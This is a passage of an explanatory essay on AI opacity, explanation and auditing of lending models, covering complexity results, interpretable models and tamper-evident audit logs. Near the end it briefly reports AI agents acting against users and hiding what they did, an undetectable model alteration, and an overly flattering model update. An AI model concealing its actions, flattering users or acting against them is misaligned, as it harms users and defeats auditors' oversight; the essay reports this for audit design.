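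Researchers agree less on whether the mismatch can be fixed. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates "accidental" opacity, which developers should reduce, from opacity "per se", which comes from the model's complexity and prevents even experts from following the model. It recommends managing the second kind rather than trying to eliminate it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) attributes what it calls "standard" opacity to the method of processing, much as Burrell does. It says that avoiding this opacity would take massive changes in the practice of data science but is "not impossible".

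*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) asks how far the scientific method around a model relieves or aggravates the worry about its opacity, a question Burrell's examples leave out. It cites work in cosmology, where researchers combine machine learning with simulations that incorporate known physics, and where one philosopher argues that the models contribute to scientific understanding. A lender usually has less to compare its model with, because no established theory of repayment specifies what a sound model should find.

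*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the broadest version of the claim, that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle. Taken literally, this includes a digit reader with 25 hidden units. Burrell's evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. She inspected one small network and found no strokes in it, while people who inspected similar networks thought they could see some. Showing that a network is opaque in principle would require proof that no method of inspection could succeed.

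## Whether the opacity can ever be removed

One argument that opacity is permanent starts from the limits of human readers. Others start from the number of rules a model could follow or the time a computer needs to find an explanation. None of these arguments relies on inspecting particular networks.

### More steps than a person can check

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed his account of opacity for computer simulations in fields such as high-energy physics. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies it to machine learning. Humphreys (2009) defined a system as "opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if X does not know at that time all the elements that matter for understanding it. Zednik takes these elements to be steps or states that X could cite to explain the output. Humphreys called the opacity essential when X cannot come to know all the elements.

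Large models seem to meet this condition. If a network has a billion weights and uses each once per run, a person checking one multiplication a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to check a single refusal. Humphreys suggested in 2004 that such a process would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that the checking could take longer than a human lifetime, so a process that is transparent in principle could still be opaque in practice. She also denies that speed is the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine the code and logs after it finishes, which is when auditors work.

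Checking every step of a model is not enough to understand it, and may not be necessary, although the argument assumes that the two are the same. At one multiplication a second, a person could work through the digit network's 1,885 weights in about half an hour and still not know how much each hidden unit contributed to the answer. Creel distinguishes knowing which rule a program follows, how its code carries out the rule, and what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. People can have one kind of knowledge without the others, and one may be enough for their purpose. For example, cosmic rays corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and an engineer looking for such errors needs to know about the run and the hardware, because the code may be faultless. Similarly, the record of a refused loan might show that a clerk typed an income of 4,500 instead of 45,000.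 A second run with the right figure would show whether the mistake changed the result, even if nobody understood the weights.

On Humphreys's definition, opacity also depends on who needs to understand the system and what resources they have. Zednik too discusses a system that assesses loans. A bank teller only has to know what the input fields and the main output mean, while an engineer has to know which parameters or learned features to adjust. An examiner has to establish whether the system complies with laws on privacy and discrimination. Zednik points out that Humphreys meant what is possible in practice, which depends on an agent's time, money and computing power. Better methods of analysis therefore make it possible to understand more systems, although Zednik accepts that some may stay opaque even to the most powerful methods. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* interprets the definition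 as allowing degrees of opacity.

"Essential" opacity is less permanent than the word suggests, because Humphreys defines opacity relative to a particular agent at a particular time. The argument proves that a person with pencil and paper cannot survey a large model, but an auditor with a computer and newer software is a different agent at a later time, so the proof does not cover that auditor.

### Most possible rules have no short description

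The counting argument holds for any reader. Suppose a bank records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and a lending rule assigns "accept" or "refuse" to each one, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. Listing a rule's 1,024 decisions is always enough to specify it, and takes 1,024 bits. The question is whether a shorter description could also specify it.

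Most rules have no short description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) counts at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, each of which can describe only one rule. A rule that makes a yes-or-no decision from ten yes-or-no facts can be written as a table of 1,024 decisions, so there are 2^1,024 such rules. There are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, enough for fewer than one rule in eight million. This count is the same whatever language the descriptions use. A patient reader could still go through a table of 1,024 decisions, but with thirty facts the table has over a billion.

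Rao measures the complexity of a model by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. He proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This is close to true by definition, because a simpler explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a shorter description of the model. From results like this he concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error.

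Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's accuracy to the argument. Their inequality says, leaving out small terms, that

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answers

Prediction error here measures how improbable the right answers are under the model, on average, and complexity is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into its right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answers have a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's error is 200 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 800 bits. In a complex environment, a model therefore either predicts badly or needs a long explanation.

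In this theorem, an explanation is "completely faithful" only if a program could use it to compute the probability of each output for every input, to any desired precision. A refusal letter can be entirely accurate about one refusal without meeting this condition. The inequality also matters mostly for models with long outputs, such as text or images. For a single loan decision, the right answer is yes or no, which takes only a few bits to produce, so the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. The first piece of advice suits auditors well, but the second would do harm if a regulator took it as permission for banks to give false reasons, which the theorem does not support.

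### Why trained models are not typical rules

The counting argument covers every possible rule, but no trained model is a typical one. At 32 bits per weight, a file of about 60,000 bits specifies everything the digit network does. If every pixel were simply black or white, a full table for its 64 pixels would have 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion, and a typical rule would need a description roughly that long. Any model that fits on a computer is far shorter than that. But nobody can read even 60,000 bits of weights, so a compact model isn't necessarily readable.

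Some evidence suggests that networks favour rules that can be described much more briefly than the networks' weights. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which rule each draw produced. The most frequent rules were all simple, as scored by a standard compression measure, even though complex rules so outnumber simple ones that a random choice among rules would hardly ever give a simple one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of work on yes-or-no data that found the same preference across many ways of drawing the starting weights. These are tiny problems, and a rule that compresses well can still be hard for a person to understand. But the results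 do undermine any argument that a particular bank's model has no short description because most rules have none.

An auditor rarely needs the whole rule. To find out whether any single fact would have changed a refusal, she can run the ten-fact model ten more times, reversing a different answer each time, and ignore the other 1,013 rows of the table. Rao's results include this case, since he shows that an explanation restricted to a region of inputs can be far simpler than one for the whole model. Other audit questions concern every row. Checking whether a particular fact, such as living in a certain district, ever changes the outcome takes 512 comparisons with ten facts, but about 550 billion with forty. The difficulty then is computing time, which is the subject of another group of theorems.

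### How long it takes to find a short reason

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single decision. They included the problem of finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are.

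Suppose a lender adds 5 points for a missed payment, 3 for a low income, 2 for less than a year in the job and 1 for a recent move, and refuses anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant with all four has 11 points. Her missed payment and low income add up to 8, so they guarantee a refusal whatever else is true of her. No single fact guarantees a refusal, so this pair is a smallest sufficient reason. Her low income, short time in the job and recent move add up to exactly 6, so they also guarantee a refusal, and dropping any of them would break the guarantee. The lender could truthfully give either reason, and the second leaves out the missed payment.

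Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first is a decision diagram, a generalised decision tree that checks one input at a time and never checks the same input twice on a path. The second is a perceptron, which adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, as this lender and Burrell's spam filter do. The third is a multilayer network like the digit reader.

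| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is a smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems that fast in every case, and the known methods can take time that doubles with each extra input. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, according to standard but unproved assumptions. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a multilayer network's decision involves both searching through sets of facts and checking whether a set is sufficient. Forty facts form over a trillion sets, and checking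 one set of five could mean trying 34 billion combinations of the other thirty-five. For a perceptron, the computer just takes the facts that count most towards the decision, one after another, until the remaining facts can't change it.

The entry for decision diagrams is surprising because finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, the standard example of a model that people can read. The facts on the applicant's path through a tree still give an auditor a sufficient reason, though not necessarily the smallest. How hard a model is to explain depends on the question. If someone fixes a few facts and asks how many possible applicants with those facts the model would accept, the count is fast to compute for a diagram but hard for a perceptron.

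Later research supports this. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies statements such as "even if your income had been higher, the bank would have refused you". These are as hard to compute as the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and again easier for perceptrons and diagrams than for multilayer networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) covers a common type of network that splits the space of inputs into regions and behaves like a simple formula within each. A program can explain why the network gave its output by describing the region the input falls in, which takes time proportional to the number of neurons. Explaining why it did not give a different output requires searching neighbouring regions. The first region searched may be enough, but in the worst case the time doubles with each additional neuron.

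### Changing the model or the question

Some networks are easier to explain because of how their designers built them. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each input and the model adds up the results. Earlier work found that the search for a smallest sufficient reason in such a model takes only about as many checks as there are inputs. In each check, a verification program tries to prove that no permitted change in the remaining inputs can alter the decision. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that letting even small groups of inputs interact makes the search as hard in the worst case as it is for networks in general.

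They also found two ways around this. One works when the interactions are sparse. The other uses a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which the program finds by calculating the worst case for each group of inputs separately and adding up the results. These reasons are valid but may contain more facts than necessary. On nine benchmarks, their methods gave much smaller reasons than standard algorithms did, often in less time, and the models were considerably more accurate than purely additive ones.

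Questions about a model's decisions as a whole can be easier to answer than questions about one refusal. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider which input columns are enough to predict a model's output with, say, 95 percent probability on average over a fixed dataset. A program can start with all the columns and remove them one at a time until any further removal would take the average below 95 percent. The remaining set contains no unnecessary column, though a smaller set may exist. The procedure is fast for any model that runs fast, including neural networks.

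The method works because an extra column never makes the output less predictable on average, though it can for a single applicant. For example, a low income might make refusal 90 percent likely, and learning that the applicant also has a guarantor might lower that to 40 percent, even though the model refused her. Finding the smallest set of columns that explains a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks, and unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. An auditor with last year's applications could therefore learn which columns mattered across the whole file and still lack a smallest set that explains a particular refusal.

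### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If the standard assumptions are true, these theorems rule out a method that is fast for every network and every applicant. They don't show how long the search takes for one bank's model. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and do not claim that computing time is the definitive measure of interpretability.

Auditors can also accept a reason that isn't the smallest. The usual software starts with all the facts and drops each one if a verification program can prove that the rest still guarantee the decision. The result contains nothing superfluous, but it may depend on the order in which the software tests the facts. For the applicant with 11 points, software that tested the missed payment first would drop it and keep the other three facts. A bank that wanted to keep the missed payment out of its letter could choose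 that order, so the auditor should record the order or try several.

Hardness also affects the bank and the auditor differently. The bank may need a very long search to prove that certain facts guarantee a refusal, but an auditor who suspects that this explanation is wrong needs to find only one applicant with the same facts whom the model accepts.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a person who trains a model can alter it in ways that no efficient test will detect.

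### Remediable opacity, and explanation without transparency

Frank Pasquale, the legal scholar whose proposal for confidential audits Burrell discussed, used "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility". His book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about secret algorithms that control money and information, and a law can end that secrecy. Pasquale's definition fits the mismatch Burrell described less well, because disclosure doesn't remove the mismatch.

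Arguments about whether opacity is permanent tend to leave out the decision to use an opaque model, such as a bank's choice of a model with a billion weights to assess loans. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, describes "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time to be of use to the person responsible. It leaves open whether this inability comes from physical reality or from a judgment about costs and benefits. In a loan department, it could easily come from such a judgment. Even if nobody can make the model readable, the bank may be able to replace it with a readable one, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

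Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, takes the opposite approach and accepts that some machines will stay opaque. A sociologist, she treats explanation as a form of communication. When people explain what they did, they reformulate it and give the listener something extra that suits the question, without revealing their neurons or even all their thoughts. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. Esposito thinks it is a double standard to ask machines for the process behind a decision but people only for reasons. A machine could explain itself in the same way, usually with information different from what it used to reach the result.

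Esposito is right that explanation and transparency are separate. Without looking inside the model, the bank can show that a clean payment record would have changed the result. But her test of success is too weak for an audit. A letter that falsely gave "insufficient income" as the reason would pass it, because the applicant could send in payslips and argue her case well, even though her income hadn't decided the result. Esposito concedes that people may still misuse the machine's results after a successful explanation, but an auditor first needs to know whether the explanation is true.

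The comparison with people also supports her position less than it seems to, because auditors don't simply accept what people tell them. An auditor who interviews a loan officer will look for documents that back up the account. In one respect a model is easier to check than the officer, because the auditor can rerun the stored version with one fact changed.

### Opaque now, to unaided people, or in principle

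"Nobody can explain this model" may be a claim about the present, meaning that people have tried the existing methods and failed to find which calculations led to a refusal. Such a claim can be true but soon be out of date, because researchers are getting better at interpreting the internals of networks. It should include a date and a list of the methods tried.

A claim that the model is opaque to unaided people is safer. It is and will remain true for a network with a billion weights, because even a trained person would need 32 years to work through each refusal. But it matters little for an audit, because auditors can use computers, although they have to either trust the software that summarises the model or check it too.

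The counting argument comes closest to proving that a model is opaque in principle, to any reader with any tool. It rules out short, complete descriptions of most possible rules, but a bank's model is not picked at random from those rules. A failed search for a short description wouldn't prove that none exists, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general. Even if the bank could prove that its model has no short, complete description, the auditor could still remove the missed payment, run the model again and see whether the refusal stands.

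## Models built to be readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

### Why Rudin objects to explained black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. She argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, "the explanation would equal the original model" and nobody would need the original. An imitation that matches the bank's model on 90 percent of applicants describes it incorrectly for the other 10 percent.

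Two models can agree about an applicant for different reasons, so an auditor who runs both learns only whether they agree. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica used race in a simple model of COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model imitating COMPAS can use race to reproduce its scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

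Rudin's argument is strongest against imitations of a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as that an applicant would have got the loan with a clean payment record, can be exactly true of an opaque model. She still thinks such statements are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the people making those decisions often have to weigh facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it if they could read the model.

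### A rule list for predicting arrests

Rudin's main alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
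4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list makes about as many errors of each kind on that county's data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. Longer questionnaires also give clerks more chances to make typing errors. If clerks independently get each of 130 answers wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

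share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward data in under a minute. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* also tested how stable the result is. When that 2017 paper restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, the program found the same list on all ten training selections from the data.

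The three rules predict an arrest for a man of 19 with no record, but not for a woman of 19 with three prior offences. Being readable doesn't make the rules fair, but it lets anyone see that their treatment of young men is questionable. A defence lawyer can object to it without testing the model or hiring an expert.

### An additive model for the refused loan

Additive models suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as income. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives their general form as

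y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b₀ is a starting value, each x is one input and each f is a curve that converts that input into points. The one-line loan formula is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves instead, and again with invented numbers, the applicant who earns 45,000 and has one missed payment and three years in the job might score as follows:

| Input | Shape of the curve | This applicant |
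|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Same for everyone | 300 |
| Income | Rises with income, levels off at 120 points | +95 |
| Missed payments | 0 for none, −70 for one, −90 for two or more | −70 |
| Years in the job | Rises slowly, levels off at 30 points | +10 |
| Total | 400 needed | 335 |

An auditor can see from the curves that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 70 points and that the score would otherwise have been 405. She can also work out, without running the model, that the highest possible score with one missed payment is 300 + 120 − 70 + 30 = 380, so the bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment, whatever their income or job. If the bank's written policy is that staff weigh missed payments against other factors, the curves are inconsistent with it.

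The curves describe the model and may not accurately describe the world. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a related kind of model, warns that learned rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or sampling methods, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal.

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, so that a short time in the job can count for more when income is low. Each pair needs a surface instead of a curve, and a model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the surfaces learned by popular methods are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against knowledge of the field. It replaces them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six benchmarks. An auditor should therefore look at the surfaces before accepting an additive model as readable.

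### The cost in accuracy on tables

Burrell thought a model simple enough to understand was unlikely to be very useful. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, similarly describes a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful facts such as age and income. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model she helped build won a prize.

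Her explanation is that limited data usually allows many models to be about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular bank will find one.

In broader comparisons, readable models do perform worse. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tabular data, gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. The table shows results for tuned models, each combined from several versions. The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model that includes interactions between pairs of variables.

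| Model | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Many decision trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive | 1292 | 14.4% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026), which uses the same ratings, states that a model rated 400 points higher than another should win 91 percent of the time. By that formula, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 80 percent of datasets. The last column suggests that the additive model loses by smaller margins than its number of defeats might imply.

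Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report a better result for their own additive model. On 300 datasets it came 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. But the model includes a surface for every pair of inputs, and these surfaces are its hardest components to read. Part of the extra accuracy comes from them, since a version without pairs did worse on some of the datasets tested.

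They also tested the models on cases unlike the training data, such as a lender's applicants in a new market. For each table, they removed regions from the training data and tested the models on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 tables, though two tables account for more than half of the average advantage. Their plots show curves bending sharply where there are no data, so an auditor needs to know how many past applicants each part of a curve is based on.

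The best opaque models have since improved. In *TabAbax* (2026), Kumo-Tabular ranks first on a leaderboard of 99 methods and 51 datasets, winning about 95 percent of its comparisons without tuning. The gap between the best opaque models and additive models has probably grown since 2025.

A bank would also have to try several readable models on its own loans to find the best one. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. Additive models and short learned formulas did best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default. Burrell's claim about useful models looks too strong for credit scoring, where a readable model would probably lose some accuracy but still be useful.

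### Images and language

A reader would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel in an image. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarity scores. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. However, the similarity scores also come from a neural network, so a reader can see which patches matched but not why they scored as similar.

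The most thorough attempt for language models comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with most of their weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each unit with few connections for a person to trace.

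The researchers trained the models, most of which had eight layers, only on Python code. They tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

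The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether one list is inside another. It averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The long list did cause the mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The explanation predicted an error that nobody had yet observed, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible story about the units.

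Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher's working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which were chosen because they seemed simple. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and have begun linking sparse models to ordinary ones to study the ordinary ones.

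A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. Because its test models were also small, a bank that wants an AI agent to handle loan applications can't expect this method to produce a readable one. The bank could still use an additive model to make the decision and the agent to collect documents and draft letters. An auditor could then see how the additive model calculated the score, but would have to check separately that the agent had copied the income correctly from the payslip.

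### Whether people use readable models well

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

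People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

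Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

The participants were members of the public using a model, so the results apply more directly to loan officers than to auditors. An auditor with the formula can test what it predicts for a small apartment with many bathrooms before one comes up for sale, but she has to think to test that case. A bank that relies on staff to catch errors should flag unusual applicants whether or not its model is readable.

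### Why a firm might still choose an opaque model

Vendors have a commercial reason to prefer opaque models. A company can charge for COMPAS scores but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be readable if its owner published it. The owner also isn't the one harmed when a wrong score keeps someone in prison. A bank that builds its own model may lack analysts who know how to make a readable one.

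Audits can add another reason. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm that chooses how explainable to make its system. Explainability makes it cheaper for the firm to find and fix its own violations, but may also help the regulator to find them. The firm's expected fine is

chance of a violation × chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it × fine

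If these are 20 percent, 50 percent, 30 percent and 1 million euros for an opaque model, the expected fine is 30,000 euros. A readable model that raises the chance of detection from 30 to 90 percent raises the expected fine to 90,000 euros. The opaque model is therefore cheaper for the firm unless readability saves it 60,000 euros elsewhere or makes violations much rarer.

In one theoretical analysis, audits always encourage explainability if it doesn't affect detection. If it greatly improves detection, firms may deliberately make their systems harder to understand. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their systems are can make this worse, because a regulator may then concentrate on the readable ones, where audits are more likely to succeed. The analysis isn't based on observations of real firms, but it gives regulators a reason to set a minimum standard of explainability instead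 of relying on audits to encourage it.

Rudin proposes two rules that would also change the incentive. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank could satisfy the milder rule with a half-hearted attempt at a readable model, so an auditor would need the bank's data to train one herself and compare the results.

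## Records of what ran, on what data, and who approved it

An auditor who wants to train a readable model on the bank's own loans needs a record of which loans the bank used. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, set a demanding standard for such records in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He calls a system traceable if people can establish how it worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. For the refused loan, the records would have to show the model version, the inputs, who selected the old loans for training, and why the bank considers the applicant's years in the job.

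Ojewale and colleagues, citing Kroll, use the word in the narrower sense of linking an outcome to what produced it. Software can collect most of the information needed to make that link.

### From events to an auditor's query

Their design starts with emitters, small pieces of code attached to the tools that engineers already use. When something happens, an emitter sends a record to a store that accepts only additions, which auditors later search.

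The technical events include the start of a training run, a test result, the release of a version, a change to its settings and the triggering of a safety filter. The records include the code and dataset versions and a checksum of the model, a number calculated from the model file that lets anyone confirm later which file it was.

Human decisions go into the same store. An approval might authorise a version for use. A waiver lets someone depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a statement by a named person, for example that the bank had a licence for its data. Each record lists the person responsible, the reason, the versions concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. If an engineer released a version on Tuesday and the committee approved it on Thursday, the auditor can see that from the order of the records, without comparing engineering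 logs with the minutes of meetings.

All records share the same core fields: a record number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, and two hashes that protect the record. An auditor can use the shared identifiers to find everything that happened to the lending model between two dates, or the settings active on the day of the refusal. She can also compare two approved versions to see what changed. Regulated industries could add their own rules, such as requiring approval before any release.

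A log of every loan application would contain a great deal of personal data, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries, with references to fuller logs under stricter access controls. An auditor can use a hash of an applicant's file to confirm that a copy of the file is genuine, but she can't recover the applicant's income from the hash. If the bank deletes the fuller log after six months, an auditor who arrives two months later can prove that the model received some input but not what it was.

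Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python and concluded that it can fit into existing work with little effort. They leave the question of how auditors would use the records in practice to later research.

### A chain of three records

A hash is a number of fixed length that a program calculates from a record. In this design, each calculation also includes the previous record's hash, so every hash depends on all the records before it. The Python version uses SHA-256, a standard formula whose results are too long to work out by hand. A toy formula shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The first calculation uses 1 in place of a previous hash.

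Suppose a committee approves version 7 of the lending model, but an engineer mistakenly puts version 6 into service, which refuses the applicant with 345 points. After she complains, someone at the bank changes the 6 in the second record to a 7, so that the approved version seems to have been running.

| Record | Original calculation | Stored hash | Calculation after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
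| 1. Committee approves version 7 | 31 × 1 + 7 = 38 | 038 | 31 × 1 + 7 = 38 | 038 |
| 2. Engineer releases version 6 | 31 × 38 + 6 = 1,184 | 184 | 31 × 38 + 7 = 1,185 | 185 |
| 3. Model refuses at 345 points | 31 × 184 + 345 = 6,049 | 049 | 31 × 185 + 345 = 6,080 | 080 |

The auditor's program repeats the calculations, gets 185 where the log has 184, and reports a mismatch at the second record. If the culprit had also overwritten 184 with 185, the program would have found the mismatch at the third record, because the stored 049 was calculated from 184. The toy formula is easy to cheat, since a release of "version 1,006" would also produce 184. Nobody knows a practical way to find altered text that produces the same result under SHA-256.

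A culprit who can rewrite the whole log doesn't need a substitute. The formula is public, so he can change the second record and recalculate every hash after it. The log then ends in 080 and passes the check, unless someone outside his control recorded the original 049. He can also delete the latest records, because the first two still match each other when the third is gone. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that claim is too strong for a plain chain. Their design has options that would fix this, such as regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.

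A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. If the engineer had typed 7 while releasing version 6, the stored hashes would have been 185 and 080 all along, and every later check would have succeeded. To catch either problem, the auditor needs evidence from another source. The software that runs the model could calculate a checksum of the file it loads, which would not match version 7's. Or the auditor could run version 7 on the applicant's data herself. If the score isn't 345, something in the record is wrong.

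The culprit may be an AI agent rather than a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents tried to hide what they had done. In October 2026, METR called on companies to treat observability tools, the software that lets people see what a system is doing, as security-critical. A bank that lets an agent handle loan files should at least deny it permission to edit or delete its own log.

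### What the order of events leaves out

Ojewale and colleagues say that audit trails provide traceability of sequence and structure "but not causal explanation". Suppose the log shows that the bank released a new version of its model on 3 March and refused the applicant on 10 March. The old version might have refused her too, which the auditor can check by running it on the same data. If the old version approves the loan, the change of version made the difference, but the auditor still doesn't know what in the new weights was responsible.

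The same limit applies to their hypothetical bank chatbot that recommended an unsuitable mortgage. Even with a complete trail, investigators would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to understand why this customer received bad advice.

Even a developer that knows what it changed may not know which change mattered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and it could only suggest that they may have caused the problem in combination. To test this properly, its engineers would have to build versions with different combinations of the changes, and even three changes allow eight combinations.

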